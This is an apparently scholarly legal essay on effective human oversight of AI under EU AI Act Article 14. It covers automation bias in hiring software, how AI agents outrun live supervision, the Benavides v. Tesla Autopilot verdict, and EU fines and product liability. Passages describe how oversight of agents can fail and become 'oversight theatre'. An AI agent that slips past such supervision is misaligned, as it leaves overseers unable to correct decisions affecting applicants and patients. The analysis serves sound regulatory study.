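Laux and Ruschemeier find a matching duty for deployers in Article 26(2), which requires overseers to have the necessary competence, training and support. They argue that what is necessary depends on what overseers are expected to do under Article 14. If the legislature thought automation bias important enough to name in binding text, deployers should also have to make their overseers aware of it, to the extent that deployers control its causes.

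A deployer could reply that the legislature chose to name the bias only for providers. Laux and Ruschemeier claim only that their reading is possible and, in their view, plausible. Their reading seems the better one, because the support that deployers owe their overseers covers workload, which is one of the causes.

Laux and Ruschemeier would not accept a mere on-screen reminder, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and a provider cannot know that it is without checking whether the warning works. Some useful measures do not raise awareness of bias. For example, a hospital may reduce a recruiter's bias by halving her caseload. Laux and Ruschemeier would therefore like the harmonised standards to refer to the current state of research, so that providers, and ideally deployers, have to keep up with what works.

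A provider that fears a fine could also overcorrect by designing its software to make recruiters distrust every ranking. Laux and Ruschemeier think the Act may give providers an incentive to do this, since it covers over-reliance but not the opposite error. Needless corrections would harm both the employer and the applicants whom the software had ranked correctly.

### Why bias is hard to prove in a single case

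Suppose a rejected nurse complains that the recruiter deferred to the software. The record shows that the recruiter agreed with the ranking, but the recruiter might have reached the same view without it. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that a single decision will rarely be enough to prove automation bias, because researchers normally need many decisions to detect it. To count the cases in which the AI had changed an expert's correct judgement, Rosbach and colleagues had to have each expert judge the same image alone first. A hospital has no earlier judgement to compare with the recruiter's decision. It could reconstruct the recruiter's work as an experiment afterwards, but that would usually cost too much.

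Proving bias also requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier imagine a provider whose fairness test requires a minority group's selection rate to be at least 80 per cent of the most successful group's. An employer shortlists three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75 per cent. The process fails the provider's test, but the employer may still consider it fair, and courts applying EU non-discrimination law have relied more on context than on statistics. If the parties cannot agree that the shortlist was wrong, it is very hard to show that bias caused the error.

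For now, they consider expert testimony the most practical evidence. An expert could examine what the recruiter had learned about automation bias and check the timestamps on her decisions for signs of inattention. This shifts the inquiry from her state of mind to her working conditions, which are much easier to document.

### Six hundred applications in one day

In an invented example, software ranks 600 applications for nursing posts, and the hospital gives one reviewer an eight-hour day to check them. Even without a break, she has only 48 seconds for each, and tests have shown that a proper review takes four minutes. The software is well designed. It shows each application with the reasons for its rank, lets her change the order, and sends nothing until she has decided.

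At four minutes each, 600 applications take 40 hours to review, so the hospital needs five reviewers for the day but has only one. The staff rota and time stamps show that she could not have done the job, so nobody has to prove that she was biased or careless. The failure is organisational, and the hospital could fix it by assigning four more reviewers, giving her five days, or processing only 120 applications a day.

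The provider could make the work easier, but the hospital's problem would remain. A clearer display that cut a proper review to two minutes would still leave 20 hours of work. The software could also select the doubtful rankings for review. At the two review rates in the READY test, the reviewer would have about 178 or 235 applications to check, which would take nearly 12 or nearly 16 hours. These rates come from a different setting, so they only illustrate the scale. Selection is safe only if the software can identify which rankings are likely to be wrong.

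Now suppose that the software emails rejections to the bottom 500 applicants as soon as it finishes ranking, before any reviewer can open the list. Adding reviewers would not stop mistaken rejections from going out. The reviewers might find the mistakes afterwards and write to the nurses again, but some of those nurses would already have taken other jobs. The hospital could lower the score below which the software rejects people, but this would not reliably protect a nurse whose registration the software had misread. The simplest fix is to hold the emails until someone has reviewed the list. If the software has no setting for this, the provider has to build one.

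Or suppose the software waits for approval but shows only a name and a score. Five reviewers now have four minutes for each applicant but nothing to examine. The hospital can still give them the original applications if these are easy to get from its own recruitment website, but adding staff won't help if the software holds the only copies and does not display them.

Real cases may combine these faults. A hospital might assign one nurse to review the output of software that even five reviewers could not have supervised effectively. The hospital's staffing would still be inadequate, but better staffing would not have prevented the failure. How the law should treat the hospital and the software's provider in such a case is a separate question.

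### AI agents under Article 14

The hiring software described so far only produces a ranking. An AI agent could run the whole recruitment round. It might read the applications, look up registrations, write to referees, reject some applicants and book interviews for others, perhaps passing parts of the work to other agents.

*Regulating AI Agents* argues that Article 14(4) assumes control that is difficult to establish over AI agents. The provision requires systems to be designed so that overseers can monitor their operation, but a person cannot follow hundreds of steps as they happen. Reviewing the steps one at a time may not help either, because steps that look harmless individually can together exclude a group of applicants. The output is also harder to interpret when it is a long chain of actions instead of a score.

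The power to reverse an output is useful only if someone can return the system to an earlier safe state, which is impossible once a referee has read a confidential email. Stopping the system automatically requires someone to have predicted the events that should trigger the stop, which is hard if the agent works in unfamiliar situations. A person can press a stop button instead, but only if she notices the problem in time.

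Companies can limit agents to short runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, of which 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Ordinary oversight is still possible at that length. But much of the commercial appeal of agents lies in longer runs, so the survey is a poor guide to how companies will want to use them.

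Baum and colleagues reply that people can set rules and stopping conditions before a run, then read the record afterward and revise the rules. They draw on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of supervision, in which a supervisor plans the work, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. Automation makes monitoring the hardest of these to do well, so they would put more effort into planning and learning.

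They also connect this approach to the abilities in Article 14(4). A readable record helps people understand and monitor the agent. Rules written as reasons, such as "a career gap alone does not count against an applicant", help people interpret what it did. Automatic triggers that hand a case to a person, and the power to revise the rules, help people override or stop the agent.

The argument works better for some of these abilities than for others. Article 14(1) requires effective oversight during the period the system is in use. That period can last for months and include many runs, so planning and inspection between runs can plausibly count. But Article 14(4) requires that overseers can disregard or reverse an output "in any particular situation". If the agent wrongly rejects a nurse and no trigger refers her case to a person, rules written beforehand have not given anyone that power.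 *Constitutive vs. Corrective* accepts that advance rules and later reviews shape the process without changing an individual decision already made. Baum and colleagues therefore present their approach as a supplement to live intervention. In recruitment, for example, the agent could book interviews freely but hold every rejection for approval.

Their account also separates the failures that each party controls:

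| What goes wrong | Example in recruitment | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The rules are incomplete | The hospital forgets to say how to treat foreign nursing registrations | Deployer |
| The system cannot apply a rule as intended | It turns "consider career gaps fairly" into a fixed deduction | Provider |
| The agent breaks a rule | It rejects an applicant whom it should have referred to a person | Provider |
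| Nobody properly reads the record | The hospital files the logs unopened | Deployer, or the provider if the record is unreadable |

The boundary between provider and deployer may move in practice. Baum and colleagues leave open whether a deployer might substantially modify an agent by writing detailed rules for it, and so take on the provider's duties as well.

They also concede that the rules and inspections could become "oversight theatre", a set of documents that satisfies an auditor while nobody controls the agent. Inspection also requires someone to read long and mostly uneventful records, and attention fades during that kind of task. They list the volume of records at which inspectors lose vigilance as a question still to study. Moving oversight to the end of a run removes the need to react within seconds, but the deployer still has to provide enough people and time.

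Baum and colleagues think that the agents now in use probably do not meet the conditions their approach requires. If a high-risk agent cannot be overseen effectively without meeting those conditions, they would postpone its deployment until it can be. They treat that decision as part of the overseeing party's moral responsibility, so a hospital could not excuse itself by saying that the agent was already on sale. On the strict reading of Article 14, the provider should not have put the agent on sale either.

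## How a jury divided blame in Benavides v. Tesla

On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami divided responsibility for a fatal crash in which supervision of a Tesla's driver assistance had failed. It assigned 67 per cent to the driver and 33 per cent to Tesla, which had designed the system. According to Insurance Journal, this was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal accident involving Autopilot.

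The fullest account of the crash is in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. Judge Beth Bloom issued the order five weeks before the verdict to decide which claims could go to trial. Tesla and the plaintiffs agreed on most of the facts in it.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

George McGee bought a 2019 Model S early that year, partly for help with a 100-mile drive between Boca Raton and Key Largo. On 25 April he was a few miles from home on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road that pedestrians often use. The road had no central divider and was mostly unlit. According to the owner's manual, Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, but he could still use it on Card Sound Road.

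Away from highways, Autopilot's speed control limited the car to 45 mph. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph while Autosteer kept steering. The display showed a message that the speed control would not brake while he was overriding it. The car crashed 66 seconds later.

The driver was on the phone to American Airlines, trying to book a flight, when he dropped the phone and bent down to find it (Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*). The road ahead ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. The car detected the stop sign, the stop line, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. About 1.65 seconds before impact, Autopilot switched off and showed a visual alert, which the driver was unlikely to see because he was looking at the floor.

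The Tesla hit the Tahoe and pushed it into the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

"Oh my God, I wasn't looking," McGee told the emergency operator. He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet, and that nothing had prevented him from stopping. At 62 mph, a car takes about 11 seconds to cover that distance.

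Tesla maintained that pressing the accelerator had suspended the speed control and automatic emergency braking, but the plaintiffs disputed this. Both sides accepted that McGee had not pressed the pedal far enough to switch Autopilot off altogether.

### Twenty-three lockouts in three months

McGee's car estimated his attention from the torque his hands applied to the steering wheel. If he ignored three warnings, it locked him out of Autopilot for the rest of the drive, which Tesla calls a "strikeout". He got 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, or about one per commute.

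The lockouts had little effect because the car treated a drive as over once he put it in park. McGee would pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and resume Autopilot. This took him two and a half minutes on average. According to the car's logs, he used Autopilot for 84 to 91 per cent of his driving time. On the day of the crash he had already received one strikeout and five audible warnings, and one more chime would have locked him out again.

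In the crashes NHTSA studied, the monitoring did not detect that drivers had stopped paying attention. McGee's car repeatedly detected his inattention, and Tesla recorded it, but the penalty was so mild that he could treat it as a short stop on the way home.

### Two accounts of the cause

Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause. He had admitted looking down and running the stop sign, and he knew that spotting stop signs was his job. Tesla also argued that he was driving manually when he reached for the phone, because he had overridden the speed control by pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs' own experts accepted that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash, and that McGee was better placed than Tesla to avoid it in the last five seconds.

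Tesla also disputed the link between its design and McGee's behaviour. Drivers reached for their phones long before Autopilot existed, and drivers without it have run the same stop sign. The plaintiffs' two main experts, Mary Cummings and the forensic engineer Alan Moore, conceded that McGee might have been distracted without Autopilot. Cummings admitted that she could only speculate about what he would have done with his phone.

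The plaintiffs did not deny that McGee had been careless, but they argued that manufacturers must guard against foreseeable carelessness, and that McGee's was a predictable result of a system that did much of the driving and required little of him. McGee's testimony helped them. He said he had thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would keep him in his lane and avoid crashes, even though he knew he was responsible for the car.

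Moore thought any one of several changes would have prevented the crash. Tesla could have confined Autopilot to the roads it was designed for, or suspended a driver for a week after a strikeout. If the car had braked or sounded an alarm when it detected the obstacles, he said, there would have been time to avoid the Tahoe or at least hit it more slowly.

He argued that if suspensions had lasted a week, McGee would either have paid more attention to avoid losing Autopilot or kept getting strikeouts and probably been without it on 25 April. Tesla replied that longer suspensions would also have changed when later strikeouts occurred, so nobody could know whether McGee would have been suspended that day. Bloom found this persuasive but thought the jury should weigh it.

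In either case, McGee might still have tried to pick up the phone from the floor. But a driver who has to steer cannot look away for long before the car drifts out of its lane, so there is good reason to think Autopilot made his long look down more likely.

The two sides were partly talking about different periods. Tesla's argument that McGee was better placed to prevent the crash is strong for the last five seconds, when only he could have looked up. It is much weaker for the three months before, when only Tesla could have changed the rule that let him use Autopilot again after every lockout.

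### What the judge let the jury decide

On a motion for summary judgment, a judge interprets the evidence in favour of the party opposing the motion, here the plaintiffs, and asks whether a reasonable jury could find for them. Bloom therefore did not decide which account was right.

Florida has two tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, a product is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and omitting that design made the product unreasonably unsafe. Bloom held that plaintiffs can succeed on consumer expectations alone, without proving that a better design was available. Because the consumer-expectations test covers foreseeable use, a manufacturer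 cannot defeat a claim merely by showing that the driver ignored an instruction. The AI Act's duty to design oversight for reasonably foreseeable misuse rests on a similar idea.

Tesla relied on SAE guidance that the driver of a Level 2 car decides when and where to use its features. Bloom answered that a jury could find it dangerous to leave that choice to the driver alone, even though the driver was responsible for it. The car's navigation system could identify the class of road, and Tesla already blocked Autosteer when a door was open or a seatbelt was unfastened. There was evidence that at least two other manufacturers had confined their systems to suitable roads by 2019. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but cannot order recalls, had recommended such limits to Tesla and other carmakers after a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016.

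Bloom held that a defect counts as a cause of an injury if it was, more likely than not, a substantial factor, even if it was not the main cause. McGee's confession did not clear Tesla, because McGee and the defect could both have contributed substantially.

The failure-to-warn claim depended on how the danger was defined. Manufacturers need not warn of obvious dangers, and Tesla said that every licensed driver knows the danger of not watching the road. Bloom instead asked whether it was obvious that a driver could not rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision. She thought reasonable people could disagree, given the product's name and what Tesla and Elon Musk had said about it. She also pointed to a survey Tesla had commissioned in Germany, in which 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself. That is only 7 per cent, but it is too many to call the system's limits obvious when the danger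 is this serious.

She then looked at how Tesla had communicated the danger. The messages on the car's screen told the driver to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over, but did not mention that he or someone else might die if he didn't, so under Florida law they were instructions, not warnings. The manual did mention death and serious injury, and its wording appeared clear. McGee had never read it, which would normally defeat the claim. But Cummings had testified that the electronic manual was hard to access, so Bloom let the jury decide whether Tesla was partly to blame for his not reading it.

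Bloom rejected several parts of the plaintiffs' case:

- They had no evidence that McGee's car differed from Tesla's intended design, so the claim of a manufacturing defect failed. They had asked her to keep it alive because AI was new and complex.
- Their claim of negligent misrepresentation failed because Benavides Leon and Angulo had never relied on anything Tesla said.
- Moore could not tell the jury that Tesla had trained drivers too little. He had not explained what training was missing or how it would have helped.
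- Nor could he testify that releasing Autopilot as "beta" software created a significant risk, because he had not explained what "beta" meant for a car.

She did allow the plaintiffs to seek punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. In Florida car-defect cases, the test is whether the manufacturer showed a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. Bloom thought a reasonable jury could find this, because the NTSB had warned Tesla, there was evidence that Tesla had the technology to restrict Autopilot, and Tesla had not done so.

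### The verdict and its arithmetic

The jury set total compensation at $129 million. The law firm Hanson Bridgett reports that $59 million was for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla has to pay 33 per cent of the total.

| | Compensation set by the jury | Tesla's 33 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million | $19.47 million |
| Dillon Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
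| Total | $129 million | $42.57 million |

The remaining $86.43 million is McGee's share. He had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant at the trial, and Tesla does not have to pay his share. EU law treats cases with several liable parties differently.

The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, which were not reduced by its percentage of fault. Tesla therefore owed $242.57 million, usually rounded to $243 million. Some early reports, including those listed on Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, gave $329 million, which is the full $129 million in compensatory damages plus the punitive damages. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Electrek (2026).

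How much Tesla owed depended heavily on who was hurt. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most people killed in Autopilot crashes were the drivers. In most American states, a driver who was 67 per cent at fault would recover nothing from Tesla, even if the same jury found the same defect. The plaintiffs here were bystanders with no part in supervising the car, so McGee's fault reduced what Tesla owed them but did not eliminate it. If most victims are drivers who get nothing, manufacturers will pay for only a fraction of the harm their designs contribute to.

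### Supervision that was possible but poorly secured

A driver could have supervised McGee's car, and the verdict does not imply otherwise. An attentive driver would have had about 11 seconds to see the junction and stop, and the brakes worked. A driver who followed the instructions would not have had Autosteer on, because the manual ruled out using it on that kind of road. For either reason, this is not a case of supervision that is infeasible by design.

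The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had done too little to make drivers supervise the system. They said Tesla let drivers use it where it was not meant to work, measured their attention crudely and gave them little reason to change when it found them inattentive. A manufacturer can be liable for such failures even if the driver could have supervised the system and admits that he didn't. This part of the case is useful for AI oversight because the same reasoning could make a provider liable if its hiring software records a recruiter approving rankings without reading them and keeps working as before.

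McGee's record is consistent with the argument that supervision was infeasible in a looser sense, because he was bound to lose concentration after so many miles of uneventful driving. But the record can't establish this, since it covers only one driver, and 23 strikeouts may be far more than most owners received. Cummings knew of no study showing that Tesla drivers on Autopilot reach for dropped objects more often than drivers without such systems.

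Tesla's 33 per cent share is also specific to this case. The jury did not say how much of it was for the missing road restriction, the weak monitoring or the poor warnings, and another jury could have assigned Tesla 20 or 50 per cent on the same evidence. If nobody could have supervised a system, the supervisor's share ought to be far smaller than McGee's, but we cannot tell from *Benavides* how much smaller.

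### The ruling of February 2026 and the appeal

Four weeks after the verdict, Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn it or order a new trial. Tesla repeated that the car had no defect, that McGee was the sole cause and that it had given extensive warnings. It also argued that she should not have let the jury hear Musk's statements, evidence of dissimilar accidents, or evidence about Tesla's handling of the crash data, including suggestions that it had deleted some. If the verdict stood, Tesla wanted the compensatory damages cut to $69 million and the punitive damages cut as well. The $69 million must refer to the total compensation, since Tesla's own share was already smaller.

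In February 2026, Bloom refused to set aside the verdict. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had offered no new argument (Insurance Journal).

Tesla's appeal, No. 26-10858, is before the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. On 9 July 2026, several outside groups filed briefs supporting it. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the Chamber wrote with three other trade associations, argues that the verdict punishes Tesla for offering one safety technology without adding three more: geofencing, which would have blocked Autopilot on that road, a camera to watch the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. Florida law judges a product by the state of the art when it was made, and the brief says that none of the three was customary in 2019. It adds that no car then on sale would have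 prevented the crash, and that braking for hazards outside the lane would make cars brake unnecessarily and risk being hit from behind.

The last point is a fair objection to demanding more automatic braking, but it doesn't apply to geofencing or driver-monitoring cameras, since neither makes a car brake for obstacles that aren't there. The brief also says that McGee "overrode every safety feature", although the parties disputed before trial whether he had.

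The plaintiffs had answered the state-of-the-art argument before the trial. They said that General Motors already confined Super Cruise to suitable roads, and that the NTSB would not have recommended such limits in 2017 if they had been technically impossible. They asked for a "far less deadly" car, not a perfect one. Tesla replied that the rival systems let drivers take their hands off the wheel and so needed stricter safeguards. That distinction has some force, but it does not explain why a hands-on system should work on roads that its own manual excludes.

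The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the finding of liability. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise advocacy group, argues that Florida law rules them out if a manufacturer complied with industry standards, took steps to reduce the risks, or was less to blame than someone else. It relies on *Tesla v. Banner*, in which a Florida appeals court refused in February 2025 to allow punitive damages over another Autopilot crash because the system was state of the art and met all industry and regulatory standards. Bloom had declined to follow *Banner* because, she said, that case was at an earlier stage and its record had no evidence that Tesla knew of the danger, that other manufacturers had avoided it or that Tesla could have done the same.

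The foundation's point about the other party's blame would apply to many Level 2 crashes. The driver of a Level 2 car is always supposed to be watching, so after a crash like McGee's the driver will often carry most of the fault. A manufacturer that knew its customers had stopped watching, and did nothing about it, would then escape punishment in the cases where its indifference mattered most.

Tesla also disputes the amount of the punitive damages. It argues that Florida caps them at three times the compensation, counting only the $42.57 million that Tesla has to pay. That would make the cap about $128 million, which the jury exceeded by about $72 million. If the whole $129 million counted, the cap would be $387 million and the award would be within it. Tesla and the foundation also argue that the US Constitution allows no more than a one-to-one ratio of punitive damages to compensation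 here, which would reduce the punitive damages to about $43 million.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia sided with Tesla, according to a Chinese news report, 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). They asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least apply the three-to-one cap. A bill to limit manufacturers' liability for driver assistance had died in a Florida Senate committee in March, though its sponsor could bring it back. By early December 2026, no decision from the Eleventh Circuit had been reported.

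### Other crashes, other answers

Tesla won the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, in California in 2023, but two differences make that verdict easier to reconcile with the Miami one than it looks. The California driver had been drinking, and Marquette University Law School suggests that the jury found it easy to clear the company. Alcohol can explain a driver's failure even if the design did not contribute, whereas McGee's logs showed that his inattention was closely tied to his use of Autopilot. The California jury also decided a different question, whether the car had a manufacturing defect. It found none, and Bloom had dismissed that kind of claim before the Miami trial.

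Prosecutors have also charged drivers. In December 2019, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot left a freeway in Gardena, California, ran a red light and hit a Honda Civic, killing both people in it. Los Angeles County charged the driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with vehicular manslaughter. He pleaded no contest, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to probation. The criminal court could not assign a third of the blame to Tesla, as the Benavides jury did, because Tesla was not charged. His conviction therefore does not settle whether a better design would have kept him watching the road.

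In Texas in 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which "overrode" the car's driver-assistance system, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Law360 calls the system Autopilot, while Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, calls it Full Self-Driving.

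McGee also had his foot on the accelerator, but he pressed it lightly enough that Autopilot went on steering, and he was relying on it to do so. A driver who floors the pedal has taken over the car's speed completely, and better attention monitoring might not have changed the outcome. But investigators would still want to know why the driver did it and whether confusion about what the car was doing contributed. NHTSA was also investigating the crash in July.

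Juries seldom decide such cases, because Tesla usually settles. In September 2026 it settled a suit over a 2023 crash in California, in which a Model S with Autopilot on hit a fire engine at about 70 mph, killing Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez and badly injuring his brother. The judge had allowed the family to argue that Tesla misled buyers about what Autopilot could do (IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026)). Mendoza was driving, so a jury might have had to decide whether his share of the fault left his family any damages to recover. The settlement terms are confidential.

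## Who answers under EU law when supervision was never feasible

A jury in Miami decided in one trial who was to blame for a failure of supervision and how much Tesla had to pay the victims. In the EU, these are separate matters. A market surveillance authority can punish a company or take its product off the market even if nobody has been hurt, but victims receive no money from any fine. They have to sue in a national court, under rules that depend on the kind of harm. A rejected nurse and an injured patient can therefore end up in very different legal positions, even if nobody could have supervised the software in either case.

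### Fines for providers and deployers

Article 99 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets the same maximum fine for a provider whose design does not allow effective human oversight and a deployer that fails to staff or support that oversight. The maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A software company with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €60 million, and a small one with a turnover of €10 million up to €300,000.

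When setting a fine, the authority must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and whether the company acted intentionally or negligently. It must also consider how far the company was responsible, given the technical and organisational measures it had taken. The authority fines the provider and the deployer separately, each for its own breach, rather than dividing one fine between them as a jury divides fault. It could therefore fine both heavily or only one.

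Each member state decides how far its authorities may fine public bodies. A public hospital could therefore escape a fine that a private clinic would have to pay for the same understaffing. Article 99's limits on fines also cover the deployer's duties in Article 26, but not the fundamental rights impact assessment, for which member states set their own penalties. Authorities cannot fine anyone for breaching the high-risk oversight duties until those duties apply, in December 2027 at the earliest.

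### Orders to correct or withdraw a system

Apart from any fine, an authority that finds a system non-compliant under Article 79 requires the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days. That may be long enough to add a setting that holds back rejection emails, but probably not to rebuild a scoring system so that recruiters can check it. A provider whose system has a deeper design fault may have to take it off the market while fixing it.

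If the company does not act, the authority can ban or restrict the system in its own country. It must inform the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must restrict the system too.

Article 82 of the AI Act allows an authority to demand changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. The dispute over technical feasibility in Article 14 therefore matters slightly less. On the lenient reading of Article 14, a provider may lawfully sell a system that nobody can oversee in time. The provider would avoid a fine for the design, but an authority could still require it to remove the risk.

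### Proving that the design prevented supervision

An authority that blames the design must rule out one customer's staffing and rules as the cause. This is easy if the software emails rejections before anyone can open the list, because no reviewer's skill or workload would make a difference. The authority can run a test batch and watch the emails go out. EU rules on product checks let authorities buy samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. The AI Act also gives them access to the provider's documentation and test data, and to the source code if other checks prove insufficient.

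The case is harder to prove if people can intervene in theory but rarely manage to. The authority would first have to specify which errors the overseer was supposed to catch. It would then need evidence that competent people, trained and staffed as the instructions require, still missed too many. That evidence could come from a trial with planted errors, of the kind Langer and colleagues discussed, or from the records of several employers. If recruiters at ten well-staffed hospitals all miss the same kind of mistake, one hospital's workload cannot explain it. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias is hard to prove in a single decision, but this matters less here because the authority is judging a design across many decisions.

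Logs may not contain what the authority needs. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, explains that a basic log records what a system did, when it did it and whether it had permission. To establish that a person could have intervened, a record must also show who was authorized to intervene at that moment and how much time they had. Janssen notes that the Act's logging rule does not, on its face, require this information. A provider could therefore keep complete, tamper-proof logs that don't establish whether a person could have intervened.

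The argument is persuasive when applied to reconstructing a single event, although by July 2026 Janssen had only planned an experiment to test it. An authority examining a product in general depends less on logs because it can also try the product out.

The provider must test its system against the Act's requirements, document the results and demonstrate compliance when an authority asks. If it never tested whether people could oversee the system, the authority can fine it for the missing tests without proving that oversight was impossible. But the fine would not establish whether anyone could have supervised the system, which a court may need to know later.

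### A claim for compensation without proof of carelessness

The main EU law for people injured by a product is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), number 2024/2853, which replaces a directive from 1985. It makes manufacturers strictly liable, so they must pay for harm caused by a defective product even if they were not careless. The injured person must prove the harm, the defect and the causal link between them.

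The new Directive expressly treats software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The only software it exempts is free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. A company also counts as a manufacturer if it puts its own name on a product, builds a product for its own use, or substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market or into service. These rules roughly match the ways a deployer can become a provider under the AI Act.

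The Directive makes manufacturers, importers, distributors and some others in the supply chain liable, but not ordinary deployers. If a hospital only uses the software, a patient has to sue it under national law, usually for breach of contract or negligence. The provider that designed the human oversight may therefore have to pay even if it was not careless, while the patient will often have to prove carelessness by the hospital that carried it out.

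### When poor oversight makes a product defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the manufacturer presented the product, its foreseeable uses, the safety requirements that apply to it and the needs of its intended users. If the product is meant to prevent harm, they must also consider whether it failed to do so.

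Foreseeable use includes some misuse. In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council give the example of a machinery operator who loses concentration. They also say that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A provider of a patient monitor could not escape liability by telling nurses to watch a screen for twelve hours without a break. NHTSA and Judge Bloom took a similar view of drivers' lapses of attention.

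The Directive does not mention human oversight, but its test for defectiveness can easily cover it. A product that is safe only under supervision that nobody can perform is not safe. A provider may still rely on supervision that ordinary staff can perform, so a missed alert does not prove the product was defective.

A better product or a later update does not prove a defect. If, after an accident, a provider changes its system to give earlier alerts, the patient still has to show that the old alerts were inadequate. A recall counts as evidence but does not create a presumption that the product was defective.

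Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available while it controlled the product. This would seldom help a provider whose system was too fast for anyone to supervise, because a simple trial would have revealed the problem. The defence does not cover a defect that was discoverable but hard to fix.

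### Evidence and presumptions

Someone injured by AI will rarely know how it works. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate, and to present it in an understandable form. A patient could ask for the provider's tests of how quickly nurses responded to the AI's alerts. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may read the documents.

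The court must presume a defect in any of these situations, though the manufacturer may then prove otherwise:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence it was required to disclose.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use.
- Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, for instance because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

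Article 14 of the AI Act requires oversight to prevent or minimise risks to health and safety, so it looks like the kind of requirement whose breach triggers the Directive's second presumption. A patient who proves that a system breached Article 14 would then not have to prove separately that it was defective. The presumption also applies when a product cannot keep logs that the law requires.

The AI Act's late start weakens the link between Article 14 and product liability for now. The new liability rules cover products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, but Article 14 does not apply to AI in medical devices until August 2028. Until then, patients will have to rely on other safety laws or on the level of safety people are entitled to expect.

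The presumption for difficult cases may be the most useful for claims about AI. Under the recitals, claimants need not explain an AI system's characteristics or how these make their case hard to prove. They must still show that a defect was likely. The Directive separately presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect. If proving the link is excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that it is likely.

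But someone the patient has not sued may hold the best evidence about supervision. The Directive imposes a disclosure duty on the defendant but leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. If the patient sues only the provider, she may have trouble getting the hospital's staff rota and response times. The provider may also want these records, to argue that the hospital was to blame.

### Why the victim can claim the full amount

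Under Article 13 of the Directive, a manufacturer owes the victim full compensation for harm caused by a defect, even if a third party's act or omission also contributed. The manufacturer can then try to recover some of the money from the third party under national law.

In *Benavides*, Tesla owed only 33 per cent of the $129 million compensation, matching its share of the fault. Under a rule like Article 13, the victims could have claimed the full amount from Tesla, less anything already received from the driver. Tesla would have had to pursue him for his share, and would have borne the loss if he couldn't pay. The Directive provides only for compensation, not for punitive damages like those in *Benavides*.

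A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the fault of the injured person, or of somebody for whom she is responsible, contributed to the harm. A driver injured while ignoring the road could therefore lose some or all of her compensation, while a pedestrian hit by the same car could recover the full amount. Patients and job applicants are usually in the pedestrian's position because they do not supervise the system that harms them.

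Article 13 applies only if the product was defective. If the alerts arrived in good time and a nurse ignored them, the provider may owe nothing. The feasibility of supervision can therefore determine whether the provider is liable at all, and later how much it can recover from the hospital, but it does not determine what percentage of the damages the patient receives.

### Which countries have adopted the rules

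Member states must turn the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. The Directive covers products that come onto the market or into service after 8 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made that date one day earlier. The old rules continue to apply to earlier products.

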